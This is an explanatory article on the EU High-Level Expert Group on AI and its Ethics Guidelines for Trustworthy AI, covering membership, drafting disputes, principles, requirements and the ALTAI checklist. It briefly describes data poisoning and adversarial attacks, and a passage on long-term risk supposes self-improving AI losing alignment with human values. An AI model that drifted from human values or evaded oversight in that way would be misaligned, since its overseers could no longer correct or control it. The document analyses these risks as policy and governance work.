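# The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

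## Who was in the expert group, and how did it work?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) consisted of 52 outside experts who advised the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, from June 2018 to July 2020. Its best-known work is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of 8 April 2019, a voluntary framework for people who build, deploy or use AI systems. The group used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, refers to the Guidelines.

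Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the fullest account of the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She is frank about the difficulties but also defends the process against its critics. The AI HLEG's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* made deliberations confidential, so the main checks on her account are the published minutes and slides, and what members later told journalists.

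### The strategy and the mandate

On 25 April 2018 the European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a strategy that combined industrial policy with ethics. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) restates its three aims: to boost the EU's technological and industrial capacity and the use of AI across the economy, to prepare for socio-economic changes, and to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework. According to the Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), the deputy director-general Khalil Rouhana told the experts that Europe lagged behind the US and Asia in investment, and gave a goal of €20 billion a year after 2020.

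The Commission opened a call for experts on 9 March 2018, before the strategy came out, and closed it a month later. The European Commission (2018) hoped to have the group in place by May. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* listed the group's tasks as advising the Commission on medium- and long-term challenges, helping it reach a wider set of stakeholders, and proposing ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and democracy. In practice, the group's mandate was to produce two documents, the Guidelines for people who develop and use AI and a set of Policy and Investment Recommendations for EU institutions and national governments.

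Neither document could bind anyone. The Commission stated in its call that the group's output would not commit it to any specific follow-up. Smuha points out that expert groups cannot create binding legal rules, so the 52 members could at most recommend a law. The Commission runs around 700 such groups. Smuha writes that their reports often feed into policy but only rarely become the subject of a formal Commission communication.

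### The 52 members

The European Commission had asked for up to 30 members, and nearly 500 people and organisations applied. On 14 June 2018, it announced 52 members in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

People could apply in a personal capacity or to represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, and organisations could apply for a seat and send a representative. Everyone needed good English and proven competence in AI or a related field such as law, ethics, consumer protection or labour economics. Those applying in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest, declare their interests, and act independently and in the public interest. For organisations, the Commission considered the experience and seniority of the proposed representative. It sought a balance of gender, age and geographic origin among the individuals.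 Members of European, national or regional parliaments could not apply. The work was unpaid, apart from travel and subsistence expenses.

According to Smuha, the members came from 28 countries and 44 per cent were women. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation that held a seat in the group, counted 30 men and 22 women at appointment, which is 42 per cent women, a difference of one person.

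Their professional backgrounds are harder to establish, because the counts cover different moments and use different categories. When the Guidelines came out, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM in *No red lines*, or 26 with trade associations included, compared with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a total of 56 members, which probably includes people who joined as replacements. Breton (2022) supplied the Commission's own figures in reply to a parliamentary question, in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, and these describe the group as it stood at the end.

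| Who counted | Total | Business | Academia and ethics | Civil society and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26, of whom 23 from companies | 4 ethicists (other academics not counted separately) | 10 consumer and civil-rights organisations |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 academics | 6 civil society, 3 public agencies |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 17 academics | 6 civil society, 4 public bodies |

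The official minutes of the first meeting list 44 members present and eight who sent apologies, which confirms the total of 52. The names also support the figure of 22 women. The minutes don't give employers, so they can't confirm how many members came from each background. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists fifteen companies with people in the group at appointment, including Bosch, BMW, Bayer, AXA, Google, IBM, SAP and Santander, but does not present the list as complete. A figure of 23 members from industry is therefore plausible. Some members are hard to classify. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, and people might disagree about whether to count him as industry.

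The numbers for civil society differ more than those for business. Breton's six civil-society members and four from public bodies also add up to ten, so Klöver and Fanta may have counted public bodies as civil society. If so, independent consumer and rights organisations held about six seats. Business held between 46 and 50 per cent of the seats on every count, which the consumer organisation BEUC, itself a member, thought too high. Breton explained the share by saying that the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. When members left, the Commission chose substitutes from a reserve list, with similar profiles where possible.

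### The chair

The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the German software company SAP. An SAP employee, the AI specialist Markus Noga, was also a member of the group. The Commission had written in its call that it would appoint the chair from among the members, on the group's recommendation. At the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, Rouhana announced Ala-Pietilä's appointment and handed the rest of the session over to him. The minutes record no recommendation or vote, though members may have given their views beforehand.

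According to the minutes, Ala-Pietilä, the chair, ran the rest of the day as two rounds of small-group discussion, one on ethical themes and one on policy, with members assigned to four groups in advance and reshuffled between rounds. At the close he went over the deadlines, stressed the need to move quickly and urged members to draw on their existing networks. Formally, he was responsible for the agenda and approved the minutes, while Commission staff convened the meetings and did the secretarial work. The EUobserver reported that he also intervened on substance, telling the philosopher Thomas Metzinger to remove references to "non-negotiable" uses of AI, and this became part of the dispute over industry's influence.

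### Drafting against the clock

Two working groups shared out the labour, with Nozha Boujemaa coordinating the Guidelines and Barry O'Sullivan the Recommendations. Below them sat small teams, each under a pair of rapporteurs who led the drafting of a chapter. In slides for its October 2018 meeting in Helsinki, the AI HLEG (2018) listed four chapters for the Guidelines:

- core values, under Aimee van Wynsberghe and Nicolas Petit
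- implementation, under Virginia Dignum and Jean-François Gagné
- a checklist based on practical cases, under Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl and Saskia Steinacker
- red lines (uses of AI that should never be allowed), under Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando

Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the technology industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, and Ursula Pachl of the consumer lobby group BEUC had to write the Recommendations' chapter on regulation together. According to the slides, members had so far shown little interest in the teams on the public sector and on citizens, although the slides describe the public sector as crucial.

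Text was due in three batches, on 21 October, 16 November and 3 December 2018. The consultancies McKinsey and Accenture were among those available to help with fact-finding. EUobserver reported that members had a heated discussion about whether an EU group on AI ethics could draft in Google Docs. The Helsinki slides list the Commission's own document platform as mandatory and Google Docs as optional.

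The whole group met nine times before it adopted the Guidelines, five times in 2018 and four times between late January and 19 March 2019. The Commission had originally foreseen four to seven meetings a year. The first meeting was on 27 June 2018, according to the minutes and the Commission's announcement (Smuha gives 28 June). A first draft was due by the end of that year and the final version three months later, which gave the group nine months. Smuha mentions another Commission expert group, on digital change and labour markets, that also had nine months. That group had nine members, whereas the AI group had 52 and had to write two reports.

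People inside and outside the group criticized the deadline. The members had planned to test their checklist on real cases before releasing it, but they ran out of time and proposed a pilot after publication instead. Klöver and Fanta report that the group also broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late.

Under the group's rules, its 52 members were to decide by consensus "as far as possible". If they had to vote, a simple majority would decide, and members who voted against or abstained could have a statement of their reasons annexed. The group adopted the Guidelines by consensus. Smuha regards this as a safeguard, since no camp could impose its views on the others. Seeking consensus also gives leverage to anyone willing to walk out, because the group could not claim consensus if a block of members left.

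In Smuha's account, every member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. None did, and Metzinger, later the best-known critic of the exercise, signed with the rest. The signatures show consent to the Guidelines as a whole, but a notice on the opening page warns that members do not necessarily agree with every statement. Members argued about artificial general intelligence, hypothetical machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can, until the last hour of the last meeting before adoption. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society.

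### The AI Alliance and the consultation

On the day it announced the members, the European Commission launched the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone who registered. The expert group acted as the forum's steering group. Its members were expected to write blog posts, put questions to the forum and bring in stakeholders they knew. About a thousand people had signed up by the group's first meeting, and the Commission later put membership at over 4,000. The forum allowed more people to contribute, but they were people interested enough in AI policy to register, so they weren't a representative sample of the public.

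The Alliance was used mainly for consultation on the draft guidelines. The expert group published the draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments through an online form until 1 February 2019, a little over six weeks that included Christmas and New Year. Non-members of the Alliance could comment too. The group received over 500 comments, according to the page for the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). In the same weeks, the Commission presented the draft to religious and non-confessional organisations, according to the report of its *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The expert group also heard from representatives of the member states on 22 January.

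The group changed the text where commenters agreed. Commenters asked what to do when principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. They found the slogan of Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, since people in Europe also use systems from elsewhere. Many complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, so the group set up a small legal task force to separate the two throughout the document. Commenters were divided, much as the members were, on artificial general intelligence and on whether the draft was too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI. The group published a summary of the feedback and how it had responded together with the final Guidelines.

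### What the group produced

The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year after the Alliance's first assembly in June 2019. The full output, up to the end of the mandate, was as follows:

- **18 December 2018:** the draft Guidelines for consultation, with a first version of a paper on the definition of AI.
- **8 April 2019:** the final Guidelines, together with *A Definition of AI: Main Capabilities and Disciplines*; both are on the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).
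- **26 June 2019:** the Policy and Investment Recommendations. A pilot of the Guidelines' checklist began the same day and ran until 1 December.
- **17 July 2020:** the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a revised checklist that drew on the pilot, in which over 350 stakeholders took part according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.
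- **23 July 2020:** the Sectoral Considerations, on how the Recommendations might work in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) marks this as the final deliverable.

The definition paper began at the first meeting, when members asked what the group should count as AI. The Commission's officials favoured a broad definition and did not want the experts to spend all their time on the question. They did not object to parallel work on it, however, and Ala-Pietilä asked for suggestions for a sub-group.

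The resulting definition, in the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), covers systems designed by humans that pursue a complex goal in the physical or digital world. Such a system perceives its environment, interprets the data it collects, reasons on the knowledge derived from that data and decides on the best action. It may also learn by analysing how its earlier actions affected the environment. As a scientific discipline, AI includes machine learning; machine reasoning, which includes planning, scheduling, search and optimisation; and robotics, which adds sensors, control and machinery for acting in the physical world. Since learning is optional, a scheduling program that works entirely from hand-written rules can qualify as AI.

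## What do the Ethics Guidelines ask for, and how is an AI system checked against them?

The Guidelines have three chapters. The first sets out ethical principles, the second derives requirements for AI systems from them, and the third turns the requirements into questions that a project team can answer. The expert group wrote for "AI practitioners", which Smuha explains as everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, except end-users and consumers. Under the Guidelines, developers should build the requirements into their work, and deployers should make sure the systems they use or sell meet them. End-users should know about the requirements and be able to insist on them.

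### Lawful, ethical and robust

Trustworthy AI has three components:

- **Lawful:** it complies with all applicable laws and regulations.
- **Ethical:** it adheres to ethical principles and values.
- **Robust:** it is sound from both a technical and a social perspective, since a well-meant system can still do harm by accident.

The group considered each component necessary and none sufficient. The draft had only two, because it put law and ethics together.

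The Guidelines give guidance only on the ethical and robust components of trustworthy AI. The group assumed that practitioners already obey the law and did not explain what the law requires. A company could therefore follow the Guidelines and still break a law they don't discuss.

Ethics can also require more than the law does. Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who was a member of the expert group, gives two examples in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. It may be legal but ethically inadvisable to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, without supervision or explanation. There may also be no law requiring the designer of a home heating program to minimise its environmental impact, though doing so may be ethically advisable.

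### From rights to principles

The group started from the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It chose five families of rights that matter most for AI: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights in dealing with public authorities.

The European Commission's consultation draft shows how the derivation works. Human dignity means that every person has value as a human being. People should therefore be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To choose freely they need enough information, so a developer who respects autonomy has to obtain informed consent. The draft acknowledges that values may sometimes come before rights or principles.

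The final text has four principles, each of which the group links to articles of the Charter:

- **Respect for human autonomy** (Articles 1 and 6, on dignity and liberty). People who interact with AI must keep full and effective self-determination, so a system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them.
- **Prevention of harm** (Article 3, on physical and mental integrity). AI should neither cause harm nor make it worse, and vulnerable people need particular attention.
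- **Fairness** (Article 21 and those that follow, on non-discrimination, solidarity and justice). Benefits and costs should fall justly, without unfair bias, and people must be able to contest decisions and seek redress.
- **Explicability** (Article 47 and those that follow, on justice). Those who run a system should be open about its purpose and abilities and, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people affected.

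How much explicability the Guidelines require depends on what is at stake. An inaccurate shopping recommendation raises little ethical concern, but someone refused parole has a strong claim to an explanation. When nobody can explain why a model produced an output, the group asks for other measures, such as records that let an auditor trace what happened.

### The debt to AI4People

These principles come largely from AI4People, a project whose scientific committee Floridi chaired. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six existing sets of principles, including those of the Asilomar conference, the Montreal Declaration and a House of Lords committee. Most of the 47 principles in these sets fitted under the four commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. The project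 added explicability, meaning both that people can understand a system and that someone is accountable for it.

The draft adopted all five AI4People principles and credited the project with proposing and justifying them. In the final version, the group dropped beneficence as a principle, reworded non-maleficence as prevention of harm and justice as fairness, and moved its mention of AI4People to a footnote. According to Smuha, beneficence was among the points members disputed most. Dropping it matters because a duty to do good is more demanding than a duty to avoid harm, which a harmless but pointless product could satisfy.

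The two bodies also shared members. Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi of IBM sat in both, and Patrice Chazerand in AI4People and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl in the expert group both represented the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE. The AI4People Institute now states that the expert group "fully adopted" its framework. That is roughly true of the principles in the draft but not of those in the final text. Floridi's statement that the project's research "informed" the principles is more accurate.

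### The seven requirements

The second chapter turns the principles into requirements. The definitions in this table follow the European Commission's summary.

| Requirement | Main principle behind it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | People can make informed decisions about the system, and someone oversees it properly. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong. |
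| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | The organisation protects personal data, checks the quality and integrity of its data, and controls who has access. |
| Transparency | Explicability | People know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Its decisions are traceable, and explanations suit the audience. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and involve those it affects. |
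| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | The system is sustainable, and its makers consider society, future generations and other living beings. |
| Accountability | Fairness | Someone is responsible for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people harmed by it can obtain redress. |

The draft had ten requirements. The group merged eight of them into four pairs: robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with design for all, and respect for human autonomy with human oversight. It kept transparency and accountability, and added societal and environmental well-being. This new requirement includes some of what the draft had said under beneficence, though the group now justifies it by fairness and the prevention of harm.

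All seven requirements carry equal weight and apply throughout a system's life, but how to meet them depends on the case. On accountability, for instance, the draft suggests that money may be enough for someone whose medical claim a system wrongly rejected, while a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money.

### Human oversight

The Guidelines distinguish three forms of oversight:

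- **Human-in-the-loop** is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop** is "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with monitoring of its operation.
- **Human-in-command** is "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

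Suppose a hospital has a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A human is in the loop if a nurse confirms every ranking, and on the loop if staff help design the program and then watch how it performs. The managers are in command if they can decide not to use the program, or to use it only where nurses may overrule it. A hospital could have all three kinds of oversight at once.

The second definition is slightly odd because engineers generally use "on the loop" for a supervisor who can step in while a system is running. The group's wording places the intervention in the design stage and mentions only monitoring afterwards, so two people who both promise a human on the loop may mean different things.

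The group also says that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. The draft had tied testing to the system's degree of autonomy instead. The final version is better because even a fairly simple program can work too fast for anyone to check its decisions.

### Technical robustness

Robustness begins with security, since an attacker may target the data, the model, or the underlying hardware and software. In data poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. Model leakage exposes the model's inner workings to outsiders. An adversarial attack changes an input, sometimes imperceptibly, so that the system produces a wrong output. The draft advised developers to keep a record of all the data they feed into a system, especially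 if the system keeps learning after release.

A fallback plan sets out what an AI system does when something fails. The system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or stop and ask for a human operator before continuing. Systems that pose greater risks need more protection.

Accuracy is the ability to make correct judgements, such as classifying information correctly or predicting an outcome. Where a system can't avoid occasional errors, it should indicate how likely they are. Accuracy figures also depend on keeping test data separate from training data. The draft warns that a test is worthless if pictures of the same person are in both sets, because the system has already been trained on that person.

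A system is reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. It is reproducible if it behaves the same way when someone repeats an experiment under the same conditions. Without reproducibility, outsiders can't confirm what a developer reports about a system.

The Guidelines set no numerical thresholds for any of this. That is understandable in a text that covers uses as different as song recommendations and surgery, but it leaves each organisation to decide how accurate its system needs to be.

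### When principles conflict

The requirements can conflict. Publishing how a fraud detector works makes it more transparent but helps fraudsters, and a company that wants to check for ethnic bias may need data on ethnicity that it would otherwise avoid collecting to protect privacy. The Guidelines give the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime while subjecting people to surveillance that restricts their liberty.

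In the draft, the group said there was no set way to deal with such trade-offs and advised bringing in an ethics expert. Under the procedure in the final text, the people responsible should identify the interests and values at stake, state the conflict openly, and assess each option by the risk it poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights. They should also document their reasons, be accountable for the decision and keep it under review.

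As Smuha stresses, the Guidelines treat certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so they cannot be traded away. If there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form", which leaves room for a redesign. The Guidelines leave this judgement to the organisation that wants to build or use the system, and give no outside body the power to stop it.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

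Some critics objected to the name "Trustworthy AI", arguing that trust is possible only between people. The philosopher Mark Ryan develops this argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020). On most accounts, trusting someone means expecting goodwill from them or holding them responsible, and an AI system has no feelings and can't bear responsibility. People can rely on it, as they rely on a bridge, but that is different from trusting it.

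The group replied in the final text that Trustworthy AI refers to the whole "socio-technical" system, which includes the technology and the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it. Smuha points to the passage, which covers the trustworthiness of "all actors and processes" throughout the life cycle. This answers much of the objection, since companies and officials can keep or betray the public's trust. But the label can still confuse people, because a buyer who reads that a product is "trustworthy AI" will probably think of the product and not the firm behind it.

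### The pilot and ALTAI

Over 300 organisations had expressed interest in the pilot of the third chapter's checklist by the time it began, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* says participants could give feedback by filling in an online survey, sharing good practices through the AI Alliance, or giving an interview. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* lists fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical people. Since participants volunteered, they were probably more interested in AI ethics than the average firm.

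The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 reports, as a main finding from the feedback, that existing laws already reflected some of the requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The group had planned to present a revised list in early 2020 but released it that July, as ALTAI. It is available as a PDF and a prototype web tool. The tool's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a basis for organisations to evaluate the AI systems they develop, deploy, buy or use. *European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group released their final Assessment List* includes developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, front-line staff and procurement officers among the intended users.

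A team first assesses the system's effect on fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression. The 2019 checklist covered this in a question under the first requirement. The team then works through the seven requirements. On oversight, for example, the team says whether humans are in the loop, on the loop or in command, whether they have had training, and whether someone can safely stop the system. At the end, the web tool draws a diagram of how well the team thinks it has met each requirement and makes recommendations based on the team's answers.

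Nobody outside the organisation checks the answers. A careful team may therefore give itself a worse result than a careless one, and a customer would learn very little from comparing two companies' diagrams.

### A worked example: emergency calls in Copenhagen

In Z-Inspection, a team of outside experts assesses an AI system against the Guidelines. Roberto Zicari, a computer scientist, leads the initiative. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari et al., 2021) applies the method to a system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of such cases, and each miss delays resuscitation by the caller.

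The assessment had three phases. During set-up, the team checked for conflicts of interest, brought together experts in medicine, law, ethics and computing, and agreed on what to examine. In the assessment phase, the team described how people would use the system in practice, looked for ethical problems and compared the developers' claims with the evidence. Members first described each problem in their own words and then matched it to the four principles and seven requirements, so that the official categories would not narrow their view too early. In the last phase, the team considered what the emergency service should do.

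Evidence on accuracy came from earlier work by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues. On recorded calls from 2014, the system recognised 84 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 73 per cent for dispatchers, but it also raised more false alarms. The trade-off between missed arrests and false alarms falls within the single principle of preventing harm. In a later randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93 per cent of confirmed arrests, compared with 90.5 per cent for those without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

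The experts found tensions that accuracy figures alone would not reveal. The system could not show dispatchers why it had raised an alert, so it was hard for them to know what to do when they disagreed with it, and unclear who would be responsible for a wrong decision. The experts also questioned its fairness, because a system trained on local calls might work less well for people who speak little Danish or have a strong accent.

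The assessment produced recommendations for the emergency service, with no pass mark or certificate. It is more demanding than ALTAI because outsiders question the developers and ask for evidence. It also requires a large team of specialists, which few organisations could assemble for every system they use.

### Does self-assessment change anything?

There is little evidence that using the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) changes a team's practice, and most studies of the list have not tested this. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* applied it to pilots in SHAPES, an EU-funded project on technology for older people. Studies of this kind can show whether a team can complete the list and which questions it finds unclear. To show a change in practice, researchers would also need to know what the team would have done without the list.

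*The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) is a broader review of ALTAI's strengths, its limits and the chances that industry would adopt it. It does not compare companies that used ALTAI with similar ones that did not.

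## Did industry weaken the Guidelines?

The Guidelines leave each organisation to decide whether a use of AI is unacceptable. The expert group had first planned a chapter of red lines that would rule out some uses in advance. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association, led that work and later accused industry of having the term "red lines" removed. He is probably right about the wording, but his larger charge, that the exercise served to hold off binding law, has much less support.

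### When red lines became critical concerns

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and his fellow rapporteur, Urs Bergmann of Zalando, ran several workshops and drew up a list of red lines. The list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as in China, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document.

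Klöver and Fanta describe this as a difference in the final version of spring 2019, but the change appears to date from late 2018. On 8 November 2018 the AI HLEG agenda still gave the "Red Lines" subgroup a room and three hours. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in some of the group's workshops, describes a leaked early draft in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. That draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", listing uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The public draft of 18 December has "Critical concerns raised by AI" instead.

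The change therefore came between 8 November and 18 December 2018. According to Smuha's list of meetings, the whole group met only once in that period, on 13 and 14 December. The agenda for the first day, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Workshop* (2018), sets aside ninety minutes for "key topics" in the Guidelines but doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether members settled the matter there.

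According to the EUobserver, the chair told Metzinger after several meetings to take out the word "non-negotiable", and Metzinger says industry representatives threatened to leave if it stayed. The published draft confirms that the members had not agreed on how far the listed uses raised concerns, but it does not show who took which side. In the draft, the members asked the public for comments.

Microsoft had no seat on the expert group, but it belonged to the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, which did. In a Wired article that the Michael Dukakis Institute republished as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, Microsoft's head of EU government affairs, Cornelia Kutterer, said the expert group had "taken the right approach" by writing of concerns instead of red lines. Her comment shows that Microsoft approved of this choice, but doesn't show that the company brought it about.

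### The draft and the final text compared

The European Commission's consultation draft and the final Guidelines deal with the same four uses:

| Use of AI | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly warrants automatic identification, the default assumption is that the person has not consented. | Existing law must clearly warrant it. If the legal basis is consent, people need a practical way to give it. The default assumption is gone. |
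| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, or be able to find out. Androids can count as covert AI. | The duty is much the same, and the group suggests clear disclaimers. It asks for careful ethical assessment of human-like robots. |
| Citizen scoring | Large-scale scoring of people's morals by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy. Designers of more limited scoring should build in an opt-out. | The warning extends to private actors, and all scoring needs a clear justification. Where people can't opt out, they must be able to challenge and correct their score. |
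| Lethal autonomous weapons | They raise fundamental ethical concerns, but could reduce collateral damage. The group supports the European Parliament's resolution of September 2018. | The group drops the remark about collateral damage and keeps its support for the resolution. |

The revision weakened some parts of the Guidelines and strengthened others. The group gave up a useful presumption on consent, but it tightened the legal test for identification and extended the warning about scoring to cover companies. It also came close to setting a red line on weapons. Petitjean reports in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* that the final text backs Parliament's call for a binding international ban. Airbus, which makes military aircraft, was a member of the group when it adopted this position.

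The final text did drop one sentence from the draft's passage on citizens' rights. It said that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which was effectively a red line, although a section a few pages later was much softer on the same subject. The final passage says only that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these need safeguarding.

The draft put the concerns in the first chapter, next to the principles. The final version, as Smuha describes it, also moved them to a last section with examples of beneficial AI. A developer who goes straight from the principles to the requirements and the checklist could easily miss them.

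### The quarrel over long-term risk

The draft listed a fifth concern, and members fought over it more than over anything else. The argument was about risk under uncertainty. Current AI works only in narrow domains, and some future developments may be very unlikely. The harm from them could nevertheless be very large, so society should keep them in view and spend money on finding out more. Footnotes explained the three examples:

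- **Artificial consciousness** means AI systems with subjective experience. If it is possible, it could create a great deal of suffering in machines, and people might have to grant such systems rights. The footnote added that laboratories in France, the US and Japan already had this as their declared goal.
- **Artificial moral agents** would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. That could conflict with keeping responsibility in human hands.
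- **Self-improving general AI** would build successors more powerful than itself. It might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had put them in carefully, because nothing guarantees that goals survive repeated redesign.

Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in. The article quotes neither and does not give their reasons. Smuha names nobody, but a threat from academics fits her account, in which this dispute often cut across stakeholder groups. She writes that most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment but disagreed about whether these particular ideas counted as risks.

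Objections also came from outside the technology industry. In its *CEC contribution to AI ethical guidelines* (2019), CEC European Managers, which represents managers as employees, opposed rights for technical objects and wrote that the idea of artificial consciousness went against a human-centred approach.

The final text keeps a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, with a call to reassess them regularly. According to its footnote, some members count general AI, artificial consciousness and moral agents among such concerns, while many others find them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta therefore overstate the cut a little when they write that the section disappeared completely, leaving a footnote. But the group did remove every explanation of how the harm might come about. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on late additions that the group did not adopt. In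 *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström expresses disappointment.

Industry is less likely to have weakened the passage on long-term concerns than to have weakened the red lines. Companies were already selling facial recognition, so a ban on it would have cost them money, whereas the long-term passage was mainly a call for research.

### Metzinger's argument

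Ben Wagner used the term "ethics washing" before Metzinger did, in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, which Smuha cites for the idea of ethical principles as a substitute for binding rules. Metzinger (2019) defined the term in slides for the European Parliament on 19 March, the last day of the group's final meeting before adoption. He defined it by its purpose, as organising and cultivating ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from, or substitute for" policy-making or regulation.

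He made the case to the public in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published excerpts as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Together with his slides and interviews, it comes to roughly this:

1. Companies gain from every year without binding rules, so they have a motive to prolong debate.
2. They act on that motive by paying for and hosting discussions of ethics.
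3. Industry dominated the expert group, which had only four ethicists, and the text lost its red lines and most of its material on long-term risk.
4. What remained is voluntary and "deliberately vague", and it glosses over hard problems such as explaining a system's decisions.
5. The talk of trustworthy AI is therefore really about developing markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

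The third step is the strongest, since it rests on what he saw himself. For the second, he relied largely on events outside the group. His main example was Facebook's $7.5 million gift to the Technical University of Munich for an AI ethics institute. The institute's head, Christoph Lütge, replied in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that it had no obligation to Facebook, and that in ethics the outcome counts more than a company's motives. The last step is the weakest, since a company can want softer wording because it dislikes the original, without any plan to delay legislation.

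Metzinger also called the Guidelines the best text in the world on the subject, and said that the US and China had nothing comparable. He thought their basis in European fundamental values was excellent and the choice of principles at least acceptable. This praise is consistent with his criticism, because he was praising the Guidelines relative to other texts and criticising them relative to what the group could have written.

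As a remedy, he proposed moving the debate to the universities. He wanted an eighth of the planned AI investment to go to a European ethics centre and a network for teaching and research. He also wanted binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy, and thought that only the next Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines.

### Consumer groups, unions and funding

Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC also gave a first-hand account. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks of AI, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. Pachl also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection, since AI depends so heavily on data. She considered voluntary guidelines "far too little" and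 wanted a debate on whether product safety, data protection and liability laws still protected consumers.

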